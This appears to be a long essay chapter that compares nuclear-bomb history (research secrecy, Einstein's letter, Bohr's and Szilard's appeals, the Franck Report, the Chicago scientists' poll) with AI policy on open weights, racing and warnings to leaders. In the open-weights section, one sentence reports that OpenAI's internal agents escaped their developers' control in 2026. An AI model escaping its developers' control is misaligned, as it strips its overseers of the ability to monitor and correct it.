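If ten laboratories are each 90 percent likely to keep a secret, the chance that all of them will is only 35 percent. But Joliot-Curie overestimated the number of laboratories. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment, though both assumed that laboratories everywhere were. With two laboratories, the chance rises to 81 percent.

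Refusal was more likely because a laboratory that stays silent while another publishes loses the credit, and the secret gets out anyway. The French wanted to develop nuclear power and feared losing funding if someone else published first. They also thought a bomb was many years away, and as far as they knew, the scheme came from just two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, explains that American-born physicists were not used to thinking of their science as military, which left the work to the foreigners.

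The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues later used the term "unilateralist's curse" for this kind of problem, in which any member of a group can release something, so the member who worries least decides for everybody.

### The graphite measurement

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once war began in September 1939, but the Americans kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper, which contained calculations for a uranium and graphite reactor. Hoping to pressure Washington into taking an interest, he also arranged for Einstein to warn that the paper would be published unless somebody stopped it.

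A reactor like Szilard's needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause fission more readily. A good moderator must absorb very few of them. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi "really lost his temper". But George Pegram, the head of the physics department, sided with Szilard, and Fermi did not publish.

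In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany relied on heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon's neutron absorption could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

There are good reasons to doubt that withholding Fermi's graphite result made a difference. Soviet physicists published an accurate assessment of graphite in 1940 in the *Physical Review*, a leading American journal, and Ord notes that the Germans seem to have missed it. They might have missed Fermi's figure too if it had been published.

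The German graphite may also have been as bad as Bothe thought. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the measurements from both sides. Physicists calculated absorption from *L*, a measure of how far neutrons spread through a block:

σ(absorption) = 1 / (3 *N*² σ(scattering) *L*²)

Here *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume, and σ(scattering) is the cross section for collisions in which the neutron bounces off. Bothe and Fermi both used a scattering figure almost a fifth too low, so they overestimated absorption. The corrected absorption cross sections, in thousandths of a barn, are 7.7 for Bothe's Siemens graphite, 4.1 for the best American graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon.

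Most of the difference came from boron. A boron atom captures about 240,000 times as many neutrons as a carbon atom does, and the Siemens graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million. Bothe wrongly attributed the neutron absorption to the carbon, but he was right that this graphite was unsuitable as a moderator. Germany had also stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, in January 1940.

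The Americans nearly gave up on graphite as well. According to EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, Fermi's tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's, and graphite became practical only after an unusually low-boron coke was discovered in Pennsylvania later that year. Fermi's 1940 figure might have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite, but they would still have needed low-boron coke to make it.

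### Turner's paper and the journals

On 27 May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, wrote to Szilard about a paper he had prepared for the *Physical Review*. Turner had realised that uranium-238, the common form that cannot sustain a chain reaction, could be turned into something that might. In a reactor it absorbs a neutron, and the product then decays in two steps:

uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

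Turner predicted that the element now called plutonium would undergo fission. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, engineers can separate them chemically, which is far easier than separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. Szilard replied to Turner that his own paper was secret, which implied an official policy that did not exist. Turner then asked the journal to delay publication.

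The delay gained little against Germany, where, according to Ord, physicists had the same idea in July 1940. It may have mattered more against the Soviet Union, which learned of plutonium from spies in 1943, but Szilard had been worried about Germany.

On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a report by the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson that they had made neptunium, the intermediate step. They had not realized that their work was relevant to bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against the publication. Their protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated sensitive papers privately and planned to publish them later with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. Within weeks the committee controlled what American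 physicists published on fission, more than a year before the United States entered the war.

Breit needed only a few editors to cooperate, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory. The fall of France had also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan.

### Spies and other leaks

The army later took over and enlarged this system of secrecy, but controlling journals did not stop people inside the project from passing on secrets. John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, gave Moscow a summary of Britain's secret bomb study in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned of it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, Soviet intelligence obtained 10,000 typewritten pages in total. Historians often say this material saved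 the Soviet programme one or two years.

Withholding results also gave information away. Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals. In 1945 the American government removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second release of the Smyth report. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the missing sentence that the problem was important. After Hiroshima, nobody could hide that a bomb was possible, which had been one of the most valuable secrets.

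Ord estimates from this history that important AI ideas would leak within about two months to two years, even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos. He concludes that researchers should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful AI, because they might not have enough of a lead to finish it.

### Open weights and restricted release

AI companies have to decide whether to withhold models as well as papers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it at once, without having to build the system as a paper's reader would, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

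In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had already published their own copy, which took about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay allowed some study of the risks, but it could not have lasted much longer.

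Hinton objects to open weights, the release of a trained model's parameters for anyone to run or alter. He has compared it to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. He argues that the cost of training a large model keeps most criminals from having one, much as the difficulty of getting enriched uranium or plutonium keeps most countries from having a bomb. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model for a harmful purpose at a small fraction of the original cost.

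LeCun and others reply that open models let outsiders find faults and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the right measure is the risk open models add beyond existing tools such as search engines, but they found too little research to estimate it. This is a fair test, but models have become much more capable since 2024, so a low risk then would be weak evidence of a low risk now.

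Some companies now restrict who can use their strongest models. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index in October 2026, only selected users had access to it. Axios reported the following month that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models entirely in-house (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

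How much time such restrictions gain depends on how soon someone else releases the weights of an equally good model. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed model. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. That could be enough time to repair vulnerable software before attackers have equally capable tools, but hardly enough to negotiate a treaty. A company that keeps a model entirely in-house can gain more time if nobody steals the model.

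Withholding a model also does little about Hinton's main fear, which is that people will lose control of AI. It keeps the model from people who would misuse it, but a model can escape its developers' control before they release it, as OpenAI's internal agents did in 2026.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could not check the wartime calculation about igniting the atmosphere. In Germany, where the army distributed the research reports, Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in the Siemens graphite within months. Bothe apparently never heard of this directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's result and a better scattering figure, Bothe would have got almost the same value for carbon as the Americans. Szilard also suffered from the secrecy he had asked for. In 1940 the chairman of the government's uranium committee proposed leaving him and Fermi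 out of a meeting about their own work because the subject was secret.

Governments that hide their research also find it harder to trust each other. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations and undermine the trust needed for cooperation. An AI company that lets no outsiders examine its strongest model creates a similar problem, because rival governments have to guess what the model can do and may assume the worst.

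Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, argued to Truman in September 1945 that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from the Soviet Union without also keeping them from most American scientists. He added that Soviet spies would probably get much of the science anyway. "A secret race on atomic bombs", he wrote, "can lead to a very unhappy world." Congress nevertheless wrote strict secrecy into the atomic energy law it passed in 1946.

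## Warning heads of government directly

By the summer of 1939 Szilard had failed to keep fission research out of the journals, so he turned to governments. Over the next six years physicists made five attempts to influence American and British leaders, or the people closest to them, over the bomb. The leaders acted on advice to investigate and build a bomb, though slowly, but scientists who asked them to restrain it or share control of it had much less success.

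### Einstein's letter and the Uranium Committee

Szilard first meant to warn Belgium, because its colony in the Congo had the best uranium ore. On 12 July he and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, drove to Long Island to see Einstein, who knew the Belgian royal family. Einstein had not thought of a chain reaction, but he saw the danger and dictated a letter to the Belgian ambassador. A friend then sent Szilard to Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to Roosevelt. Sachs offered to deliver a letter to the president if somebody more eminent than Szilard signed it.

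The letter Einstein signed was more cautious than its reputation suggests. He thought a chain reaction was almost certain in the near future but bombs were "much less certain", and he suspected that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and would have to be taken into an enemy port by boat. He did not ask Roosevelt to build one. Instead, he proposed a trusted go-between who would raise money for the university experiments, from private donors if necessary.

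Germany invaded Poland before Sachs could get an appointment, and he did not see the president until 11 October, ten weeks after the date on the letter. Sachs read the papers aloud, and Roosevelt doubted that the government should get involved. By Sachs's account, he came back for breakfast and told Roosevelt how Napoleon had sent away the inventor of the steamship and so lost his chance to land an army in England. Roosevelt replied, "what you are after is to see that the Nazis don't blow us up".

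Roosevelt granted that wish by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, with one army officer and one naval officer. Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended its first meeting on 21 October. Keith Adamson, the army officer, told them that morale won wars, not new weapons. Wigner politely suggested that, if so, the army could manage with a smaller budget. Adamson agreed to $6,000 for uranium and graphite.

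Briggs reported in November that uranium might yield bombs far more destructive than anything known, and the White House filed his report. Einstein wrote twice more the following spring to press for action. Ord describes the American effort as stuck for three years in a "badly run, resource-poor committee". That fits Grace's finding that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

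### The MAUD report and Mark Oliphant

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, made the calculation that changed minds in Washington. They considered a chain reaction carried by fast neutrons, straight from fission, in nearly pure uranium-235, and estimated the critical mass at about 600 grams. The figure was far too low (a bare sphere needs roughly 50 kilograms), but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb.

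A bomb needed fast neutrons. Slow ones seemed the natural choice because uranium-235 absorbs them more readily, but a slow reaction would heat the uranium and push it apart before much of it had split. Ord notes that the American programme missed this problem for two years, until the British explained it and the solution.

A British committee code-named MAUD spent fifteen months testing the idea and reported in July 1941. Its members wrote that they had started with "more scepticism than belief", but they now expected a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 to explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They thought a plant would cost £5 million and could supply the first bomb by the end of 1943. The cost estimate was far too low, but the report gave the government figures it could plan around, which Einstein's description of a bomb carried by boat had not.

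The British sent their report to Briggs, who put it in his safe. Mark Oliphant, the Australian who headed the Birmingham physics department, flew to the United States in late August, officially to discuss radar, and discovered that Briggs had not shown the report to his own scientists. Samuel Allison, a new member of the American committee, remembered Oliphant telling them they had no right to work on anything but the bomb. Oliphant then went to Berkeley and persuaded Ernest Lawrence, who took the case to Compton and to James Conant, Vannevar Bush's deputy. Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to speed up the research and find out what a bomb would cost, and in January he approved full-scale development.

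By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million in the three years before it committed to building the bomb and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Oliphant perhaps gets a little too much of the credit, since Bush and Conant had seen a draft of the British findings in July, and the attack on Pearl Harbor in December would have made more money available anyway. But Oliphant chose well in approaching Lawrence, who could check the physics himself and had Bush's trust. In 1939, by contrast, Roosevelt had little to go on except Einstein's signature and a story about Napoleon.

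### Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and visited Los Alamos. He concluded that the Soviet Union would be able to build its own bomb after the war. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before they had a usable weapon, and to open talks on controlling the bomb without revealing technical details. Bohr expected Stalin to take the secrecy as a threat if he learned of the bomb only when it exploded.

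Bohr's go-between in Washington was Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and a friend of Roosevelt. Frankfurter reported that the bomb worried Roosevelt "to death" and that the president would welcome suggestions from London. Encouraged, Bohr went to see Churchill on 16 May 1944. Churchill spent part of their half-hour meeting quarrelling with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), to whom Szilard had proposed secrecy in 1935. Churchill said that the new bomb would simply be bigger than existing ones, and that he and Roosevelt could settle any postwar problem between them. When Bohr asked if he could write to him, Churchill said he would be honoured, provided the letter was not about politics.

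Churchill had reasons besides bad temper to reject Bohr's proposal to give Stalin some of the atomic secret. The Normandy landings were three weeks away. Britain had regained its share in the American work only the previous August, in an agreement that barred either country from telling anyone else without the other's consent. Churchill also saw the secret as part of Britain's claim to remain a great power.

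Bohr argued in a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July that, without an agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". Roosevelt saw him for more than an hour on 26 August, was charming, and said that someone would have to try approaching Stalin. Bohr left delighted. In September Roosevelt hosted Churchill at his home in Hyde Park, New York, where they initialled a note rejecting the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to seek an agreement. They also called for inquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr ought to be locked up, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", but Cherwell defended him.

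Bohr was right about the arms race. He was also right that secrecy towards Moscow achieved little, since Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project. But telling Stalin openly would probably not have prevented the race, because he had restarted his own programme in 1943 and an announcement from Roosevelt would have given him no reason to stop. The stronger argument for Bohr's plan is that there was almost nothing to lose by trying it.

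### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard had begun to worry about an arms race with the Soviet Union. He wrote a memorandum arguing that using the bomb could start such a race, in which the United States would be especially vulnerable because so many of its people lived in crowded cities. Einstein signed another letter, dated 25 March, asking Roosevelt to see Szilard. Secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling Einstein what he wanted to say, so this time Einstein could vouch only for Szilard and not for his argument. Roosevelt died on 12 April, before he and Szilard could meet.

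Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. On 28 May Szilard visited him at home in Spartanburg, South Carolina, with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, a dean at the University of Chicago. Szilard asked Byrnes to consider the long-term danger before the government tested or used the bomb.

In his reminiscences, Szilard recalled three replies from Byrnes. Byrnes said General Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia, which Szilard thought very unlikely. Byrnes also asked how the government could get more money for atomic research out of Congress without showing results for the two billion dollars already spent. Finally, he thought a display of American power might make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in Eastern Europe, and he pointed out that Szilard came from Hungary and would hardly want the Russians to stay there.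 Szilard was astonished that anyone thought the bomb would make Stalin more manageable.

Byrnes wrote in his memoirs that Szilard's "general demeanor and his desire to participate in policy making" had made a bad impression on him. On 1 June, four days after Szilard's visit, the Interim Committee took up Byrnes's proposal and recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Szilard went back to Chicago and later organised the July petition.

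A more polite visitor would probably have failed to persuade Byrnes too. Byrnes was concerned about Congress and about Soviet troops in Europe, and he expected the bomb to help him with both. Szilard's argument depended on a Soviet bomb that was still several years away, and the head of the Manhattan Project had assured Byrnes that the Russians lacked the uranium ore to build one.

### Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman

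Oppenheimer easily got a meeting with President Truman. The secretary of war, Robert Patterson, brought him to the Oval Office on 25 October 1945, when he was the most famous scientist in the country after Einstein. Truman wanted to settle how the United States would run atomic energy at home, but Oppenheimer thought the international problem should come first.

By Oppenheimer's later account, Truman asked him when the Russians would have a bomb. Oppenheimer said he did not know. Truman said that he did, and that the answer was "Never". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than four years later. At the same meeting, Oppenheimer told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman gave differing accounts of his reply over the years, and in one version he offered Oppenheimer a handkerchief. His letter of May 1946 to Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, is better evidence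 of what he felt, because he wrote it within months of the meeting. He called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" who had spent most of the time wringing his hands.

Oppenheimer's remark about blood was a tactical mistake. Truman had ordered the bombings, so Oppenheimer's expression of guilt could easily sound like an accusation. It also took up time he needed to discuss Soviet progress, about which he knew far more than the president.

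Oppenheimer achieved more by working with Acheson's advisers than by confronting the president. Before the meeting, on 3 October, Truman had told Congress that he would seek international talks, and in November he joined Britain and Canada in proposing a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Acheson, to whom Truman had complained, oversaw the 1946 report on international control that Oppenheimer helped to write, and Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations.

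### Whether the race with Germany was a mistake

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, argues against the 1939 warning in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). He argues that Szilard and his friends persuaded themselves they were racing Hitler for the bomb, although German officials decided in 1942 against an all-out programme. On his account, the Manhattan Project mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner.

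Belfield's other example is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation around 1960 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles far faster than the United States. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had four, when the United States had about forty. Belfield advises people who work on AI to find out whether a rival is really racing before they join in, to be careful when governments start to insist on secrecy, and not to give up their influence as experts too easily.

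Einstein came to regret his part. He told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing". In 1954 the chemist Linus Pauling recorded him as saying that signing the letter was the one great mistake of his life, though partly justified by the danger of a German bomb. Einstein blamed himself for more than he had caused, since the expansion of 1941 and 1942 followed from the British calculation, which the Americans might well have received even if he had signed nothing.

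Szilard and Einstein had good reason to be afraid in 1939. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany had some of the best physicists in the world, and Siegfried Flügge had published two articles that summer on how to exploit atomic energy. Ord's chronology supports them more than Belfield's argument suggests. In it, Germany reached a moderate level of political commitment in 1939 and Britain did so in 1940, when the United States was still behind both. Szilard could not have known that the Germans would reject graphite or that their leaders would lose interest.

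The two views are easier to compare with the costs written out. Joining a race makes sense if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival will otherwise get the weapon first, *H* is the harm that would result, *r* is the share of that harm your programme would prevent, and *C* is the harm your programme does. If *p* is 10 percent and *r* is one half, joining is worthwhile only if the rival's success would be more than twenty times as harmful as your programme. If *p* falls to 1 percent, it would have to be more than two hundred times as harmful.

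In 1939 Einstein was asking for experiments and ore, so *C* was small, and even a modest *p* justified them. By 1942 the Americans were committing to a weapon, and *C* was far larger. Then in November 1944 American intelligence officers read captured papers in Strasbourg and found that Germany was far from building a bomb. For the race with Germany, *p* had dropped almost to zero. Belfield's charge is therefore weak against the letter but much stronger against the last nine months of the war, when the government continued the project without reconsidering it, even though the reason for starting had gone.

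His two examples also leave out the opposite mistake, which is to underestimate a rival. Georgy Flyorov, one of the Soviet physicists who had guessed the American secret when papers stopped appearing in the journals, wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge him to build a uranium bomb. By 1943, Ord writes, the Soviet Union had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff on the problem. Byrnes and Truman then dismissed a race that was already under way. A general rule to distrust talk of races would therefore have misled them about Stalin.

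### Hinton and the European leaders

AI scientists have found it easier to reach politicians. In July 2023 Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Two months later senators held a closed forum with the heads of the large technology companies. In 2024 Hinton told the BBC that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income to cushion job losses.

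Fortune (2023) concluded in October that the major governments appeared to have heard Hinton and others "loud and clear", citing Britain's coming AI summit and the safeguards expected in the United States. The article also likened Hinton's call for a ban on battlefield robots to Oppenheimer's supposed efforts to stop leaders from developing nuclear weapons. But Oppenheimer had helped to develop them and then asked for international control, which is closer to what Hinton wants for AI in general. Vance's speech in Paris sixteen months later showed that the article's conclusion about governments was premature.

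As Hinton left the closed briefing on Capitol Hill on 16 September 2026, he warned that perhaps one year remained in which to set limits, according to Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) reports that he also criticised Trump's opposition to government safeguards. Hinton has no post to lose by speaking this way, but Byrnes and Truman each dismissed a scientist because of his manner, and a president can just as easily refuse to see Hinton.

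Hinton's largest audience of leaders was the 27 EU leaders who met in Dublin on 13 November 2026. António Costa, who chairs the EU's heads of government, had called the meeting ten days earlier in his invitation letter, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*. His stated aims, quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026), were to strengthen Europe's "competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and to contribute to international cooperation on governance. He invited two outsiders to brief the leaders, Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, a French company that is Europe's best-known AI developer. Euronews confirmed that both took part in the discussion.

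Hinton warned that day that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI, according to Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*. Sanganee's *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (2026), in the Danish newspaper *B.T.*, ran under a headline that AI would kill us in three years, a much stronger claim than the 10 to 20 percent chance that Hinton usually gives.

The leaders mostly sided with Mensch. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Costa called for faster adoption of AI, less dependence on foreign suppliers and more investment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of raising about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) and at least €500 billion for technological independence more broadly. On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said the leaders would return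 to the governance of AI in February 2027, five months into the time Hinton estimated was left.

Ukraine also took up much of the day. American envoys had flown to Dublin for talks on a peace deal, and Euronews' *Conflito diplomático com a Ucrânia ofusca a primeira cimeira sobre IA* (2026) describes a diplomatic row that overshadowed the summit. A warning about a future danger has to compete for attention with any current war, as Sachs had found in September 1939.

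### Hearing "we must get there first" again

European leaders heard a version of the 1939 argument in Dublin. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, summarized their question as how to catch up with the United States and China. They worried about depending on foreign companies, a milder fear than Roosevelt's. In Washington, where the leading companies are American, the argument is about staying ahead of China, and it comes from both officials and firms that profit from the race, whereas Szilard had no product to sell.

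Governments can also learn more about their rivals than Szilard could. Belfield advises checking whether a race exists, and it is fairly clear that the companies are competing hard, because anyone can test a Chinese model and measure how far it trails the American ones. Public tests reveal less about models that companies keep in-house, or about how a government intends to use them.

In 2022, Ord hoped that AI would escape the arms-race dynamic because the world was not on the brink of total war and AI was not a weapon. That hope has faded. More importantly, a country that built the atomic bomb first could decide when to use it, whereas the first country to build a superintelligent system may be unable to direct it, if Hinton is right that developers may lose control. Winning would then prevent little of the harm (*r* would be close to zero), and racing would be hard to justify however likely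 the rival was to succeed.

Anyone who tells leaders to hurry has to show that whoever builds the technology first could control it. Hinton has to convince leaders that AI will become extremely powerful before he can convince them that it is dangerous, but some will accept that it will be powerful and conclude that they need to have it before anyone else.

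## Objecting to the use of the bomb from inside the project, 1945

After Byrnes turned Szilard away in May 1945, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago spent the summer objecting through official channels, with a report, a poll and a petition. They had finished most of their work on the bomb and had time to think about what would follow the war. Los Alamos was still hurrying to assemble the weapon, and few people there asked whether to go on once Germany was losing. Joseph Rotblat, who left, was an exception. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, recounts that Richard Feynman, who worked there as a young physicist, ruefully admitted years later that he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

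James Franck was a Nobel-winning physicist who had worked on gas warfare for the German army in the First World War and left Germany in 1933. In *James Franck*, his grandson von Hippel (2010) writes that Franck set a condition when Compton asked him to run the Chicago laboratory's chemistry division. If the United States got the bomb first, Franck must be allowed to give his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government.

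### The Franck Report

On 6 June Compton set up six panels to consider the consequences of nuclear energy after the war, and he asked Franck to chair the one on social and political questions. Its other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. Rabinowitch did most of the writing, and the panel finished its report on 11 June.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) first considered how the United States might stay safe without an agreement. They argued that secrecy would protect it for a few years at most, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. Buying up the world's uranium would not work, since a country as large as the Soviet Union was almost certain to have some. A bigger stockpile might be dangerous, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first at America's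 crowded cities.

That left international control, which every country had reason to want. The seven scientists thought only a lack of trust could prevent it, so they cared about how the world first learned of the bomb. If the United States used it on Japan without warning, other countries would doubt that the United States "is to be trusted in its proclaimed desire of having such weapons abolished". They pointed out that the country had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them, and that polls showed the public would disapprove of using gas even if it brought victory sooner.

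The Franck Report proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. The United States could then offer to give up the weapon if other countries accepted supervision. It might still use the bomb on Japan later, but only with the approval of its allies and the American public, and perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a named area.

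Franck and his colleagues thought that if international control looked unlikely, even a demonstration of the bomb might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race sooner, and the United States could use the extra time to increase its lead if the race was delayed. They admitted that Congress might not pay for research on a weapon it had not seen, and that leaks might start the race anyway. But they opposed a surprise attack on Japan whether or not control looked likely.

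The Franck Report's case for delay was clever, but it relied on the Soviet Union not knowing about the bomb, and Soviet spies had already reported it. The scientists also had to weigh a future arms race against the lives of soldiers who might die that autumn. They acknowledged that the bomb might save American lives but did not estimate how many. Franck had written in his own first draft that the bomb would probably not shorten the war by much.

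### The forecast and the Soviet test

| Forecast by Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima |
| They might draw even in eight to ten years | In early 1956 the Soviet stockpile was about a tenth of the American one |
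| In ten years, one bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT | The Nagasaki bomb, two months later, equalled about 21,000 tons |

The first forecast was very accurate. Franck simply assumed that another great power could do what the United States had done in about the same time, roughly three and a half years. He was also a little lucky, because spying may have saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Without that help, the first Soviet bomb would have come in 1950 or 1951, and Franck's forecast would still have been much closer than Truman's "Never".

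The scientists expected the Soviet Union to match the number of American bombs sooner than it did, and they badly underestimated the bomb's power. Project rules kept people at one site from learning much about the others, which probably explains why the Chicago scientists didn't expect until 1955 a weapon that Los Alamos had nearly finished.

### The Scientific Panel's answer

Compton had already raised the idea of a demonstration at the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May. The committee asked its Scientific Panel whether it could devise one that seemed "likely to bring the war to an end" without an attack on a live target. Oppenheimer signed the reply on 16 June for himself, Compton, Lawrence and Fermi.

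Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that their fellow scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken the American position in later talks. Others wanted to use it militarily to save American lives. They thought this would also improve international relations, since they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues sided with the second group. They could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

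The Franck group judged a demonstration by whether it would make other governments trust the United States, while the panel judged it by whether it would make Japan surrender. An explosion on an empty island could easily fail to persuade Japan and still help in later negotiations with the Soviet Union. The panel addressed those negotiations but gave no evidence that destroying a city would improve them.

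The panel's four members ended by disclaiming any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised. Yet whether Japan's leaders would surrender after watching an explosion was one of those problems. The physicists could say what the explosion would look like, but like everyone else, they were guessing about its effect on Japan's leaders.

The panel also recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting their suggestions on how to cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee accepted the advice on military use and weakened the rest. According to OSTI, it decided that the bomb should be dropped without warning on a war plant surrounded by other buildings, and that Truman should mention to the Soviet Union at the Potsdam conference in July that a new kind of weapon was coming.

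### The poll of 150 Chicago scientists

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Metallurgical Laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels gave a list of five options to eight section chiefs, who showed it to members of their groups, and each voter put the number of their choice in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled. Daniels dated the poll Thursday 18 July, but that day was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before the Trinity test of 16 July, so Thursday 12 July is more likely.

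| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender" at least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a renewed chance to surrender "before full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give "an experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
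| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons", but demonstrate their effectiveness in a public experiment | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep all development of the weapons "as secret as possible" and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels did not explain what he meant by a "military demonstration". Some voters may have pictured an explosion that Japanese commanders could see but that would kill few people, and others the destruction of a real military target, followed by a pause. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* uses the same phrase for the attack that the Scientific Panel recommended. On that reading, the bombing of Hiroshima counts as option 2, because Japan then had three days to surrender before the bombing of Nagasaki.

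Counting option 2 with option 1 shows 61 percent of the scientists accepting military use in Japan, while counting it with the other three shows 85 percent wanting something short of full use first. Headlines such as Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe Hiroshima Day* reflect the second kind of reading. Because option 2 is ambiguous, it is safer to leave it out. Of the 81 people who chose another option, 23 wanted full use and 58 wanted either a demonstration away from Japan or no military use.

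The poll also left out the option Szilard was promoting that month, to publish the surrender terms and let Japan respond before any bomb fell.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard (1945), in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman on 3 July to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed the petition, which called the bombs a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years earlier. Szilard conceded only that the United States might have to re-examine its position if Japan refused publicly announced terms.

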